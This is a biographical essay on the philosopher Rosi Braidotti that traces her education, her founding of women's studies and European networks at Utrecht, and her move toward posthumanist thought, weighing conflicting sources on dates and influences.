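# The career of Rosi Braidotti, from the Sorbonne to the posthumanities at Utrecht

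## Where was Rosi Braidotti educated, and who taught her?

Rosi Braidotti (born 1954) is an Italian-Australian feminist philosopher who studied in Canberra and Paris and spent most of her working life at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. According to Rosi Braidotti's website (2026), she came to Utrecht in 1988 as its founding professor of women's studies, now usually called gender studies, and later became founding director of its Centre for the Humanities. Since the 2010s her books have dealt mainly with the posthuman, the view that "Man" was always a measure of humanity that excluded some people, and that thought should start from people's ties to other living things and to technology. She retired in 2022. Most public information about her education comes from her, often in interviews given decades later, and the dates do not always agree.

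Her discipline is Continental philosophy, a tradition of modern European thought that runs from Hegel through Nietzsche to twentieth-century France. People usually contrast it with the analytic philosophy of English-speaking universities, though the contrast is rough. Analytic philosophers tend to break a problem into precise claims and test the arguments for each, often without much regard for who first raised the problem. Continental philosophers more often work through their predecessors' texts and ask how a concept such as reason or the self gained its authority and whom it served.

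When Braidotti was a student, the newest part of that tradition was post-structuralism, a label for the work of French thinkers such as Michel Foucault, Gilles Deleuze, Jacques Derrida and Luce Irigaray from the 1960s on. The structuralists before them had argued that a word gets its meaning from its place in a system of language, not from the mind of the person who utters it. The post-structuralists agreed that meaning doesn't originate with the speaker, but gave up the idea that the system is fixed. They argued that the human subject, the "I" that thinks, chooses and means things, is neither unified nor stable, and is not the source of its own meaning. Foucault, for instance, studied how the exercise of power in prisons and clinics produces kinds of person, such as the delinquent. Irigaray, a psychoanalyst as well as a philosopher, argued that the supposedly neutral subject of Western philosophy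 had always been male. These ideas were useful to feminists, because people can remake an identity that history has made, but they were also awkward, because women were just then demanding to count as subjects in the full sense.

### From Latisana to Canberra

Braidotti comes from Latisana, a small town in north-eastern Italy. Doppiozero, an Italian cultural magazine, mentions a 1958 photograph of her mother there in its review of Braidotti's 2024 family history. The fullest account of the next few years is *Rosi Braidotti*, an entry in Enciclopedia delle donne, an Italian encyclopaedia of women. The eldest of three children, she went to high school in nearby Udine, where she studied Latin, Greek and literature. In 1970 her parents decided to emigrate to Australia. She spoke no English and began to learn it on the forty-day voyage.

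The family settled in an Italian neighbourhood on the outskirts of Melbourne, where, she told the sociologists Davis and Lutz (2000) in *Life in Theory*, "you didn't have to even learn English if you didn't want to". She never felt much affinity with Australia. Nor was she nostalgic for the Italian quarter, because she found such ethnic communities often patriarchal, racist and nationalist. "I had migration forced upon me, but I chose to become a nomad," she said in the same interview. These experiences partly shaped her later picture of the person as a "nomadic subject", who shifts between many belongings but always speaks from a particular place.

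Sources disagree about Braidotti's age when her family left Italy. Davis and Lutz say she was 14, while other accounts say 16. Her birthday is usually given as 28 September 1954, so if the family left in 1970, she was 15 or 16, depending on the month. She could have been 14 only if they left before the end of September 1969. Her schooling in Udine also counts against 14, since Italian children start upper secondary school at about that age and she would have had at most a year of it. Braidotti is also imprecise about ages in conversation. In 2022 she told DUB, Utrecht University's news site, that she was 32 when she arrived there in 1988, but she was at least 33. The year 1970 is therefore a safer guide than the reported ages, but without a sailing date she could have been either 15 or 16.

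A scholarship took her to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, and she was the first of her family to attend a university. She began in the social sciences but gave them up because, as she put it to Davis and Lutz, she could not bear "listening to other people's stories". She turned to philosophy and finished a double major with honours, in philosophy and English literature. In the middle of the decade she also began to work with radical feminist magazines, according to the Portuguese critic António Guerreiro, in *Rosi Braidotti*, an interview for the magazine *Electra*. The university gave her its medal in philosophy and its Tillyard prize. (Some profiles, Guerreiro's among them, have her at the University of Canberra. That is a different institution, which took its present name only in 1990.)

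Sources also disagree about the year of the degree. Her website gives 1978, as does Academia Europaea's *Rosi Braidotti*, her entry at a European academy of which she is a member. Monoskop's *Rosi Braidotti*, a page on an arts and humanities wiki, and the Enciclopedia delle donne give 1977. The number of sources for each year is weak evidence, since compilers of such entries tend to copy from one another or from a CV that the subject supplied. Some accounts list two awards, one in English literature in 1976 and one in philosophy in 1977. The likeliest explanation is that she may have finished in 1977 and graduated in 1978, since the Australian academic year ends in November or December and universities often hold the graduation ceremony the following year. This is a guess that only ANU's own records could confirm. In the meantime, 1978 seems the better year to give because Braidotti herself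 uses it.

### Genevieve Lloyd and Spinoza

In *Passion, Pedagogy, and Pietas*, an interview with Alyssa Niccolini about teaching, Braidotti named three major teachers at Canberra: the philosophers Genevieve Lloyd and Maurita Harney, and Ian Donaldson, a scholar of English literature. They worked in what she calls a colonial variation of the British tutorial system. A student read a paper aloud, the teacher commented, and afterwards the two might go for a walk. Decades later Braidotti still stayed with Harney whenever she was in Melbourne, and walked on Coogee Beach with Lloyd when she was in Sydney. When she once wrote to Lloyd for help finding a sentence in Spinoza's *Ethics*, Lloyd replied within twelve hours with the exact passage.

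Lloyd is best known for *The Man of Reason* (1984), a book about how Western philosophers defined reason by contrast with whatever they associated with women. In her farewell lecture at Utrecht, published as *Valedictory lecture* (2023), Braidotti credited Lloyd with naming the figure against whom universities had measured everyone else, the professor or scientist who knows best and whom nobody may dispute. But the book appeared six years after Braidotti left Australia, and she remembers Lloyd's classes for their way of doing the history of philosophy. Lloyd, whom she describes as very much an Oxford philosopher, assigned Foucault as secondary reading, as a commentator on Descartes, Spinoza and later figures. Braidotti dates this to 1972 and 1973, which is early for someone who had arrived in 1970 without English. The syllabus would have been unusual even a few years later. Braidotti told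 Niccolini that most philosophy undergraduates of the time were taught Hegel and Heidegger, or else Mao, Marx and Marcuse.

Braidotti explains the lesson by comparing it to law. In Roman-law systems, judges apply a code, whereas English common law develops through cases, with each new judgment reinterpreting earlier ones. Lloyd treated the history of philosophy like common law, as a body of texts in dialogue with one another, with no overall account of where they were heading. Deleuze, who also preferred case law to codes, did the same in Paris. Braidotti says this shared approach led her from Lloyd to Deleuze. Her account is neat and retrospective, but the overlap in what the two taught gives it some support.

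The main overlap was Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher. Spinoza rejected Descartes's division of the world into thinking minds and extended bodies. He held that there is only one substance, which he called God or Nature, and that a mind and its body are the same thing described in two ways. Human beings are therefore part of nature and subject to the same causes as everything else in it. He defined emotions as changes in a body's power to act, with joy as an increase and sadness as a decrease. In his account, reason turns passive states into active ones through understanding what causes the emotions, rather than by commanding them.

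This view would appeal to a feminist critic of the "man of reason" because, if reason is something that bodies do, no one can claim it for a sex that has supposedly risen above its body. Sandra Field (2021), in *The Politics of Being Part of Nature*, sums up Lloyd's position in similar terms, saying that following Spinoza in treating reason as part of nature brings new insight into the human condition, including its politics. Lloyd's books on Spinoza date from the 1990s, so Braidotti will have met only some early form of this reading as an undergraduate, and the mature version later, in print and conversation.

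In *Reading Spinoza Now*, an exchange in the *Journal of Spinoza Studies*, Braidotti and Lloyd (2025) discuss how reason relates to imagination and emotion in Spinoza, whether he should be treated as a model "rationalist", and what his philosophy implies for attitudes to the non-human parts of nature. They also compare "past-centred" and "present-centred" ways of doing the history of philosophy, a topic that goes back to Canberra. Three years earlier, the journal's first issue included *Memoires of an Aspiring Spinozist* (2022), Braidotti's short memoir of her own reading. Its keywords include feminism, Deleuze, Indigenous philosophy and "affirmative ethical passions", her version of Spinoza's joy, which became the basis of her ethics. In an essay on the rediscovery of Spinoza by Lloyd, Braidotti and Deleuze, Balzano finds that all three were drawn to the affirmative power of his philosophy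 and its materialism of a single substance.

Braidotti exaggerates when she tells Niccolini that nobody else taught Spinoza then. She told Guerreiro that there was a general return to Spinoza among French philosophers after the failed revolt of May 1968, as part of a turn away from Hegel and from one kind of Marxism. Her claim to Niccolini is more believable about Canberra than about Paris.

### Paris and the thesis

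Braidotti went to France in 1978 on a scholarship to the Sorbonne, although most Australian philosophers who wanted a doctorate went to Oxford. She told Davis and Lutz that the next few years were the high point of her life, but the formal teaching was not the reason. She told Niccolini that the Sorbonne spurred students on by exposing their weaknesses, on the assumption that the best would learn to cope and the rest would fail. She detected "a bit of sadism" in this. The students formed groups to support one another, read each other's work and in effect supervised themselves.

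Braidotti received her doctorate cum laude from the University of Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne in 1981. Biographical summaries give its subject as feminism and philosophy, specifically Foucault's critique of power in relation to feminist theory, and name Hélène Védrine, a historian of Renaissance philosophy, as her supervisor. The publisher Diaphanes says on its author page for Braidotti that she completed the dissertation with Luce Irigaray, whose name it misspells.

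Védrine is much more likely than Irigaray to have supervised Braidotti's thesis. Braidotti says that her Sorbonne degree was in the history of philosophy, which was Védrine's field. Védrine also directed the doctoral thesis behind Michèle Le Dœuff's *L'imaginaire philosophique* (1980), so she was familiar with feminist work. Irigaray's post was at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, not at the Sorbonne. Braidotti did work with Irigaray in these years, as she has told Guerreiro, and this probably explains the publisher's version. It is less clear what that work involved, but it may well have included advice on the thesis.

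After the doctorate she went back to Australia, briefly and unhappily, and then returned to Paris. To stay in Europe she had to recover her Italian citizenship, which took some trouble. She also began psychoanalysis, attending three sessions a week for seven years, and described it to Davis and Lutz as "dismantling and reconstructing my identity". Her first teaching post was at Reid Hall, Columbia University's centre in Paris, where Niccolini says her career started. She stayed in Paris until she moved to Utrecht, and by her own count she lived there for almost ten years in all.

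### Were Deleuze and Foucault her mentors?

Braidotti's own account of her ties to Deleuze and Foucault is more modest than those in short biographies, which often present her as their pupil and sometimes as their protégée. According to the Enciclopedia delle donne, she met Foucault, Roland Barthes and Simone de Beauvoir in Paris, and formed a long alliance and friendship with Deleuze.

The contact with Foucault that Braidotti describes was attending his public lectures at the Collège de France. Nothing in her account implies that he read the thesis she wrote about him. The lectures were open to anyone, and the Collège enrols no students and grants no degrees. By the late 1970s Foucault was, in her word, a "demigod" there, speaking to a packed hall. His courses between 1979 and 1981, while she was working on the thesis, dealt with liberal government, early Christian confession and ancient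 sexual ethics. Yet when she lists her intellectual debts for Guerreiro, she mentions the "early Foucault", so he seems to have influenced her mainly through his books, which she had been reading since Canberra.

She was closer to Deleuze. She went to his classes at Vincennes, an experimental university on the edge of Paris that, as Stivale (2025) recalls in *Deleuze, Expérimenteur*, dates from the aftermath of 1968. The classes carried no credit towards a recognised degree, and she sat in on them while enrolled at the Sorbonne. They were a seminar rather than a public spectacle, and she may have come to know him well later. But the memorial essay she wrote when he died in November 1995, republished for his centenary as *An Anti-Oedipal Tribute to Gilles Deleuze* (2025), praises his modesty and frugal life without recounting a single conversation with him. In it she calls herself an "undutiful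 daughter" and argues that his followers would betray him if they lined up as heirs to a philosophical father, the sort of lineage he had spent his career attacking.

Lloyd and Harney were mentors in the sense that they took a personal interest in Braidotti's progress. She says the French philosophers "weren't into pastoral care like Jenny Lloyd was". They gave her a method and a set of concepts, and left her to apply them to her own problems. Deleuze can fairly be called her teacher. Braidotti uses the word for Foucault too, although that is a stretch.

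### What she took, and where she objected

Rosi Braidotti's website and her interview with Guerreiro give different accounts of who influenced her most. The website names "especially" Irigaray, alongside Deleuze and Lloyd, whereas the interview names "mainly and very strongly" Deleuze, and only some of Irigaray's work. The accounts may reflect different periods, since Irigaray matters more in Braidotti's early books.

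Braidotti took from Irigaray the idea that exclusion goes deeper than law or custom, shaping the unconscious and damaging excluded people's sense of who they are. She therefore considers talk of identity shallow when it ignores identification, the largely unconscious process by which people attach themselves to an image of what they are. But she came to find Irigaray's later work "too spiritualistic". She was also impatient from the start with Jacques Lacan's psychoanalysis, which Irigaray had inherited and turned against him. Lacan taught that people become speaking subjects by entering a symbolic order with the phallus as its central term, and that desire comes from lack. Braidotti heard this as a threat that questioning the phallus would lead to chaos and psychosis.

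Deleuze, whose seminars Braidotti attended while working with Irigaray, offered an alternative. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), he and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari had argued that desire lacks nothing and is a productive force. The argument draws on his reading of Spinoza. Purdue University's *Baruch Spinoza*, a page from its archive of Deleuze's seminars, explains that this reading separates ethics from morality: morality passes judgment and feeds on negative emotions, while ethics tries to recover a power to act that those emotions have hidden. Braidotti adopted almost all of this. She regrets, though, that English-speaking readers know Deleuze chiefly for *Anti-Oedipus*, which she sees as one variation within a larger philosophy.

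Her main objection concerns "becoming-woman". In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), Deleuze and Guattari use "becoming" for a movement away from a dominant identity that does not end in another fixed one. Since the adult white man is the standard from which everyone else is taken to deviate, there is no becoming-man, and all other becomings must pass through becoming-woman, for women as well as men. In the tribute, Braidotti argues that Deleuze is pulled in two incompatible directions. By putting becoming-woman first, he agrees with those feminists for whom sexual difference is the primary division among human beings. But he also tends, at Guattari's prompting in her view, to dissolve that division into a general flux in which masculine and feminine are only two points among many. A feminist who accepts the flux has trouble explaining why women's exclusion needs its own politics. When women philosophers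 pressed him on this, Deleuze deferred to their superior knowledge, which Braidotti drily compares to Freud. She still values the concept and thinks that, even unresolved, it helps drive his philosophy beyond mere criticism.

The same quarrel runs through her first book in English, *Patterns of Dissonance* (1991). In it, Braidotti asks why French philosophers discovered "the feminine" and announced the death of the rational subject just as women were entering the universities and claiming to be rational subjects, a status they could not easily give up, never having had it. She contrasts the philosophers' metaphorical woman with the work of actual women in philosophy, notably Irigaray. In the farewell lecture she cites the book for her wider aim of holding the intellectual past to account for the people it shut out.

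How far the book grew out of the thesis is uncertain. Both bring French philosophy and feminist theory together, and the ten years between them left time for extensive rewriting. The library catalogue VIAF also lists a French title under her name, *Itinéraires dans la dissonance*, so there was probably a French text. But the thesis was about Foucault, and the book covers a whole generation. *Rosi Braidotti today* (2026), a summary on her website, gives the book's subtitle as *An Essay on Women in Contemporary French Philosophy* and does not mention a dissertation. It seems safest to treat the thesis as one source of the book, not as its first draft. In a passage that Fredericksen Neira (2026) quotes from the Spanish edition of her next book, *Nomadic Subjects* (1994), Braidotti writes that her work has no mother tongue and is only a succession of translations, which suggests that the missing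 original would not trouble her.

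## What did she build in women's studies at Utrecht?

Women's studies already existed at Utrecht when Braidotti arrived from Paris. *Records Women's Studies Arts Faculty University of Utrecht 1982-2009* (Meulmeester and Aarts, 2017), an inventory of the department's papers, traces it to informal groups of staff and students that were active by 1983. Their courses were extra-curricular at first, and by 1986 included Woman as Metaphor and Black Perspectives. In 1987, about a year before Braidotti became professor, the arts faculty began to let students graduate in one of more than thirty specialisms, including women's studies. Nobody in the Netherlands had been able to graduate in the subject before, according to *Tussen marge en middelpunt* (Waaldijk, 2023), a memoir by a historian who taught on the programme for years.

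The chair, which Utrecht established in 1988, came out of national policy. In an interview with O'Grady in *Nomadic Philosopher* (1996), Braidotti said that the Dutch state began to promote women's studies in the 1970s and created thirteen chairs across the country. Utrecht got two, one in the humanities and one in the social sciences. In 2022 she told DUB that there were fifteen, but the earlier figure is probably more reliable because she gave it only seven years after her appointment. The state also founded chairs in gay and lesbian studies, ethnic studies and environmental studies in the same period. Braidotti thinks the university had its own motive, since it was old but not yet highly ranked and wanted to be known as innovative as well as traditional.

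She also has a less flattering explanation, which she calls "repressive tolerance", a phrase from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. On this view, an institution that lets its radicals in has a good chance of taming them. Her appointment was cautious. Her first contract was for two years, and the people who appointed her told her they didn't expect her to stay longer. At the time, about 2 per cent of Utrecht's professors were women.

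*The Long March Through the Patriarchal Institutions* (Skewes and Adrian, 2021) records a 2018 dialogue in which Braidotti said that she had never held a job in philosophy and had never felt that academic philosophers accepted or respected her. By her account, most feminist philosophers of her generation left for new interdisciplinary fields, and their quarrel with the philosophy departments was never resolved. This may help explain why she took a post outside philosophy, but the Utrecht job also suited her degrees in philosophy and English literature. It was one of the first posts of its kind that any European university had advertised, and its full title, according to Waaldijk, was comparative women's studies with a focus on "Language and Image".

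### From a specialism to a research school

Braidotti took charge of a young team of teachers on temporary contracts. One of their main courses, Between Margin and Centre, ran from 1987 to 2002. Each year two teachers from different disciplines taught it together. Waaldijk, who describes the course in detail, was for years the historian, paired first with the film scholar Anneke Smelik, who became Braidotti's partner, and for longest with the literary scholar Rosemarie Buikema. Students read five to seven novels by women, such as Djuna Barnes's *Nightwood* and Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, and heard two competing approaches to each. They also wrote the life of a "foremother", a dead woman who could be a great-grandmother, a great-aunt or simply an inspiration.

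The assignment made students talk about class and empire in their own families, though Waaldijk concedes that it sounds a little naive. Some foremothers had been maids, and others had employed maids. Some had lived with Dutch men in the colonial Indies and borne their children, while others had married such men in the Netherlands. Waaldijk regards these conversations as a modest start on what the American poet Adrienne Rich called the "politics of location", the rule that a thinker should state, and answer for, the social position from which she speaks.

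Waaldijk also acknowledges that students read about racism through American and Brazilian authors but read nothing about black women in Dutch feminism, a subject she thinks belonged on the reading list. Two former students of the course, Maayke Botman and Nancy Jouwe, later published a book on that subject with the anthropologist Gloria Wekker. The department moved in this direction in the second half of the 1990s, when it taught a course on gender and ethnicity in the Netherlands and ran a centre of expertise on multiculturalism.

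In the 2018 dialogue, Braidotti says that she and her colleagues first set up BA and MA programmes and then, by 1995, doctoral training. She has the order right, but "BA" and "MA" are later terms. Dutch universities adopted separate bachelor's and master's degrees only around 2002, and Meulmeester and Aarts list the department's papers on the change under 1999 to 2003. Until then, students specialised in women's studies in the later years of a single long degree. The present master's programme in Gender Studies grew out of that specialism.

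Doctoral training began well before 1995. The inventory lists seminars for doctoral candidates from 1989, and Waaldijk recalls attending a monthly one that Braidotti led. In the early 1990s the department also ran a graduate school named after Anna Maria van Schurman, the seventeenth-century scholar who was the first woman to attend lectures at Utrecht. Visiting teachers from abroad included the film theorist Teresa de Lauretis in 1991, the writer bell hooks in 1992 and the American theorist of science Donna Haraway in 1994.

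The next step was the Netherlands Research School of Women's Studies. A Dutch research school is a partnership between universities that trains doctoral candidates in one field and coordinates research in it, while each candidate's own university awards the degree. Braidotti described this one to O'Grady as a federation of every women's studies programme in the country. Candidates spent a third of their coursework on gender and the rest in their own discipline. She had negotiated this division with the disciplines to avoid creating "the famous academic ghetto".

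A research school needed recognition from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. Braidotti said the procedure took two years. The application dates from 1994, and in August 1995 she spoke of the approval as recent. She directed the school from then until 2005. In the 2018 dialogue she treats recognition as the breakthrough that made the school possible and led to "dozens" of doctorates. Given the seminars and the earlier graduate school, recognition probably changed the standing of the training more than its content. A national body had now certified that women's studies could train researchers, at a time when scholars in the older disciplines were calling it unscientific. Braidotti told DUB in 2022 that her impatience in those years may have alienated some people, and she gave the Academy as her only example.

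"Dozens" is vague, but it is plausible for a national school. Nina Lykke, the Danish feminist scholar in the dialogue with Braidotti, says that her own programme at Linköping in Sweden awarded 29 doctorates in about twenty years. Exact totals for students and staff would have to come from the department's papers at Atria, the women's history archive in Amsterdam, and readers need permission to use them.

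Two of Braidotti's former doctoral students, Sandra Ponzanesi and Iris van der Tuin, became full professors at Utrecht. Another, Ineke Klinge, coordinated Gendered Innovations, a European Commission project on what attention to gender can contribute to scientific research. Buikema, whose name the archivists give to the period after Braidotti's, wrote her thesis under the literary theorist Mieke Bal rather than Braidotti.

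Braidotti's chair in women's studies ended in 2005, according to Academia Europaea. The introduction to the dialogue wrongly says she still held it. By then the field was better established in the Netherlands than in most of Europe. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Generational transmission and academic culture building in European Gender Studies*, the description of a research project that began in 2010, names the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom as countries where gender studies had its own chairs, teaching posts and doctoral training. In Germany, most such chairs belonged to other disciplines.

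The difference matters when people retire. Braidotti told O'Grady that women's studies at the University of Paris VII was almost wiped out because its leading figures had held ordinary professorships in their disciplines, and scholars with no interest in feminism succeeded them. She also agreed with the old idea that separate departments would be unnecessary if every discipline taught gender, but what happened in Paris is a good reason not to close them before then.

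### NOISE and ATHENA

At the same time, Braidotti was building a network beyond Utrecht. The Network of Interdisciplinary Women's Studies in Europe, or NOISE, began as an exchange scheme under Erasmus, the European programme that pays for students to study abroad. Rosi Braidotti's website dates it to 1989, while in the 2018 dialogue she says 1993. Both dates fit the inventory, in which the first brochures are for the academic year 1989/90 and teachers at the partner universities held working conferences in 1992 and 1993 to design a joint curriculum. The summer school, for which NOISE is now best known, first met in Bologna in 1994.

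Notes on partner institutions from the Universidad de Granada trace women's studies in Bologna to these exchanges. The exchanges began there in 1989, with Utrecht, Odense, York, Dublin, Athens, Paris, London, Madrid and Antwerp as partners. The summer school moved almost every year, to Odense, Bielefeld, Turku, Pisa and Ljubljana among other places, and returned to Utrecht every few years. When Davis and Lutz interviewed the sociologist Avtar Brah, she was exhausted from a week of teaching at the summer school. European money started the network, but by 2018 the network was paying for itself.

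ATHENA, the Advanced Thematic Network in Activities in Women's Studies in Europe, was a network of university programmes, research institutes and documentation centres that dealt with what its members taught and how. Its starting date could be 1996, 1997 or 1998. According to Grassroots Feminism's *ATHENA*, an entry in an online directory, an association of feminist teaching and research institutions created the network in 1996, and the European Union's Socrates education programme selected it for funding in September 1998. The applications in the archive date from 1997, and Braidotti's website dates her directorship from the same year. ATHENA's *Gender Studies Tuning Brochure* (2010) gives 1998, evidently the date of the funding.

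Membership figures vary because the network grew. The directory entry lists 80 programmes. According to Margarita Birriel, a historian at Granada, the network grew from 60 participants to 140. Tuning Academy's *Advanced Thematic Network of Women's Studies in Europe* lists members in 29 countries, from Iceland to Turkey, for ATHENA's third phase, which ran from October 2006 to September 2009.

Much of the members' work was practical, including a series on curriculum development, *The Making of European Women's Studies*, which ran to at least nine volumes. The brochure of 2010 sets out reference points for designing degrees in gender studies, so that a degree from one country would be understood in another. Several member universities went on to offer a joint master's degree, GEMMA. Braidotti was also scientific director of Gender Graduates, a doctoral consortium with European research funding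 that linked Utrecht with Bologna, Linköping, Łódź, Ljubljana, Hull and Frankfurt. ATHENA grew into AtGender, a permanent European association for the field.

In 2010 the network won a prize from the European Commission, officially called the European Awards for Lifelong Learning. Braidotti's website calls it "the Erasmus Prize of the European Commission", while her author page at openDemocracy calls it the "Erasmus Prize of the Lifelong Learning Programme" and gives the impression that she won it personally. A press release from the European Commission (2010) announced six winning projects on the theme of social inclusion, one of them Dutch, at a conference in Barcelona on 19 May. The summary doesn't name ATHENA, but Universidad de Granada's *La Comisión Europea otorga el Premio Erasmus a ATHENA* (2010) reports that Braidotti and Waaldijk collected the award in Barcelona that day. "Erasmus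 Prize" was presumably the informal name for the award to an Erasmus project. It is best avoided because a Dutch foundation has given a much better-known Erasmus Prize since 1958.

Waaldijk was on the platform because she was coordinating ATHENA by then, as she had coordinated the Utrecht department in the early 1990s. Others helped run these networks, though short biographies of Braidotti tend to give her sole credit. The archive is full of other people's minutes and timetables, and Braidotti herself nearly always says "we". She was the networks' founding director and by all accounts a very good lobbyist, and the university's rector praised her as an "active networker" when she retired.

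### The nomadic subject

During this period Braidotti published *Nomadic Subjects* (1994), which Davis and Lutz call one of the most influential and controversial studies in feminist scholarship of its time. In it she addresses a problem her French teachers had left to feminists: if the unified subject is an illusion, who acts politically, and who is responsible for their actions?

Braidotti proposes the idea of a nomadic subject, who belongs to a sex, a class, a language and perhaps several countries, but whose shifting attachments never add up to one fixed identity. She takes the figure of the nomad from Deleuze and Guattari and treats it as a "creative fiction", meant to help feminists picture women as agents instead of victims. She told LaFountain (2008), in *Deleuze, Feminism, and the New European Union*, that nomadic subjectivity is a strategy for undoing the "hard core" identities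 that survive in a globalised world, including whiteness where it is treated as the norm.

On its own, the idea of the nomad could imply that anybody can be anything. The politics of location, which the Utrecht students practised by studying their great-grandmothers, is meant to prevent that by tying the nomad to a particular body and history. In the 2018 dialogue, Braidotti called this principle feminism's greatest contribution to theory and method.

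The book is closely linked to her own life, as she acknowledges. She told Davis and Lutz that she comes from a "tradition of displaced women", whom wars forced to pack up and leave. She told O'Grady that her greatest fear was to turn into a tree, with roots, and that she supposed she had written the book partly to "express and rationalize my own need to continually move". By 2000 she had settled on calling herself a "resident foreigner" in the Netherlands, where she could choose to leave or stay.

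She also connected the idea to her work in Brussels. When LaFountain asked how her thinking on nomadism had changed, she first named the influence of her institutional practice. The European Union appeals to her as a "post-nationalist" project, in which people who belong to more than one nation or culture could have a citizenship that reflects this. She hoped legal citizenship might be separated from identity, so that a person's rights would no longer depend on being culturally Dutch or Italian. The networks were a small example of such a project, with students taking courses in several countries and associated researchers studying whiteness in Scandinavia or the writing of African women in Italy.

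The philosopher Seyla Benhabib, who was born in Istanbul to a Sephardic Jewish family and was then teaching at Harvard, objected to Braidotti's metaphor of the nomad. "Nomadism requires having many passports," she told Davis and Lutz. People still need papers at a border, and she thought the metaphor left out the power of the states that issue them. Benhabib's own figure for the feminist critic is the exile, who has lost a home and looks back at the city from outside its walls.

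Braidotti had already criticised the figure of the exile in 1994, arguing that exile and asylum are too serious for intellectuals to turn into an ideal. Talking to Davis and Lutz, she added that the exile is too detached, and that the metaphor reduces what women have in common to homelessness. She had never offered the idea of the nomad to refugees: "they already are nomads, it's not an option for them". She intended it for people at the white centre, especially feminist intellectuals, who imagine that they are settled and self-sufficient. But she accepted some of the criticism, and said she had perhaps not done justice to the pain of migration.

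The reply works as a defence of the book's purpose, but it concedes a good deal, since it limits the theory of the subject to people with a choice. Her later position is harder to reconcile with that reply. She told LaFountain that she could not accept any opposition between nomad and migrant, because it turns the migrant into the guardian of authentic experience and the nomad into an abstraction. That is a fair point about how critics read migrant writers, but it doesn't address the practical difficulty of crossing borders.

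Braidotti's career rather supports Benhabib, since Italian citizenship let her stay in Europe. The hope of separating identity from citizenship at least addresses the problem, but European citizenship still belongs only to nationals of member states. But Benhabib's alternative can be criticized on similar grounds. She admitted to Davis and Lutz that she remained in exile by choice.

### Who used whom?

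In September 2018, Braidotti and Lykke, who had worked together for more than twenty years, met in Aarhus to discuss what the German student leader Rudi Dutschke called the long march through the institutions, meaning the effort to change them from within. Both had spent their careers on it. They disagreed less about whether it had been worthwhile than about how feminism and the modern university, with its managers, targets and competition for funds, had affected each other.

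Skewes and Adrian record at length Lykke's view that feminists and university reformers used each other. Feminists of 1968 had attacked the old university, in which professors decided everything, but the reformers who swept it away turned out to want a university useful to business. The new managers didn't care about ideology, though, and if a module drew 500 students, they were content for it to be feminist. Lykke thinks this is why gender studies did better in Sweden than in countries that kept long degrees and powerful professors. In ATHENA, she and her colleagues learned to make what she calls "feminist hit and run interventions", writing applications in the language of the European Union and using the money to teach what they liked.

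Utrecht fits this only in part. The founding chair came from a government that wanted women's studies for political reasons, before student numbers could have justified it. Market pressures came later, and the inventory lists folders of teaching-load calculations, several rounds of inspections and, by 2004, a business plan for the research school. ATHENA fits Lykke's argument better. Its members used the Commission's priorities of quality assessment and comparable degrees to help establish a field that many universities had been reluctant to teach.

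Braidotti is gloomier, arguing that nobody can use such a system from outside because its critics are already its customers and employees. She says the university has come to resemble a pyramid, with academic stars at the top and teachers in insecure jobs at the bottom. She places herself near the top, among the "tenured radicals that made careers out of being radical". She also told DUB she worried that women had moved into the humanities just as those subjects were losing money and prestige.

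Lykke agrees about the teachers with insecure jobs. She says universities keep a reserve of clever people on short contracts by encouraging them to hope for the next one, and she was writing at least three recommendations a month for them. This is the best evidence that the university gained more from the bargain. Insecurity was not new, since Braidotti and her first team at Utrecht also had temporary contracts, but the field was expanding then and some of them got permanent posts.

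Braidotti and Lykke both saw worse dangers than the market. Lykke pointed to Hungary, where the government was threatening to ban gender studies, and to the Sweden Democrats, who had singled it out for attack. High enrolment can win over a manager who counts students, but not a minister who objects to the subject. Braidotti went further and suggested that the market might now be a stronger ally than the conservative nationalists in many humanities faculties. She then asked Lykke whether she would still apply for a university job if she were thirty. Braidotti said she would hesitate herself, and would rather start outside the university and negotiate from there. Lykke said she would choose activism in the arts, but admitted that having a pension made this easy to say.

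## How did she move from women's studies to the posthumanities?

Braidotti stopped directing women's studies at Utrecht in 2005, after seventeen years, and a younger team took over. She recalled in an interview, Braidotti and Regan's *Our Times Are Always Out of Joint* (2017), that the programme had a couple of hundred first-year students by then. She stayed at the university with a chair in "The Humanities in a Globalized World", according to her staff profile, Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. Rosi Braidotti*. Academia Europaea dates her title of Distinguished University Professor from 2005, but she may have received it a few years later, because the biographical note in Braidotti's *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2017), the text of two lectures she gave at Yale, says she had previously been "Dean's Professor".

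She used her new freedom to found Utrecht's Centre for the Humanities, which she directed until Wiljan van den Akker, a scholar of modern poetry, succeeded her on 1 September 2016. Sources disagree about when she started, but the best date for her directorship seems to be 2007, which her staff profile gives. Academia Europaea and the note in the Yale lectures give 2005, but that is the date of her change of post. She was also a visiting professor at Birkbeck College in London in 2005–6, so she is unlikely to have opened an institute in Utrecht then. Utrecht University's *Wiljan van den Akker new director of Centre for the Humanities* (2016) dates the founding to 2008, perhaps because the Centre's public work began that year.

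The Centre brought people together to discuss what the humanities contribute to society and politics. Braidotti described it in DUB's *Rosi Braidotti's microcosm* (2015) as "an inter-faculty platform and a critical think-tank". In April 2016 a series of interviews called The Humanities in Europe appeared on her website, presumably a project of the Centre, since she was still its director. The guests included the sociologist Saskia Sassen, the philosopher Michel Serres, the primatologist Frans de Waal and the physicist Françoise Balibar. Religion was another theme of these years. In 2012 the Mellon Foundation funded a project on religion and political belonging, with partners in the United States, Israel and Hong Kong, and in 2014 Braidotti and three colleagues published a volume on religion in public life. With the British sociologist Paul Gilroy she edited *Conflicting Humanities* (2016),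 on how to reinvent the humanities.

As in women's studies, she built networks beyond Utrecht. She was a founding member of ECHIC, the European Consortium for Humanities Institutes and Centres, and from about 2009 she sat on the board of CHCI, a similar consortium with members worldwide. She helped CIPSH, the International Council for Philosophy and Human Sciences, plan the first World Humanities Conference, held with UNESCO in Liège in August 2017. She then worked with universities in Göttingen, Bologna, London and Belgrade on the European part of a World Humanities Report. *The Edinburgh Companion to the New European Humanities* (2024), which she edited with three colleagues, probably grew out of that work.

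As head of a humanities centre, she had to explain why these subjects deserved to exist. In Davis and Braidotti's *The Amoderns* (2016), she told the writer Heather Davis that Utrecht had picked out the profitable parts of the humanities and reduced the rest to a teaching curriculum. Her best-known book, *The Posthuman* (2013), is partly a response to such pressures. In its acknowledgements, she thanks her colleagues at CHCI and ECHIC for their conversation, and her publisher, John Thompson of Polity Press, for suggesting the book.

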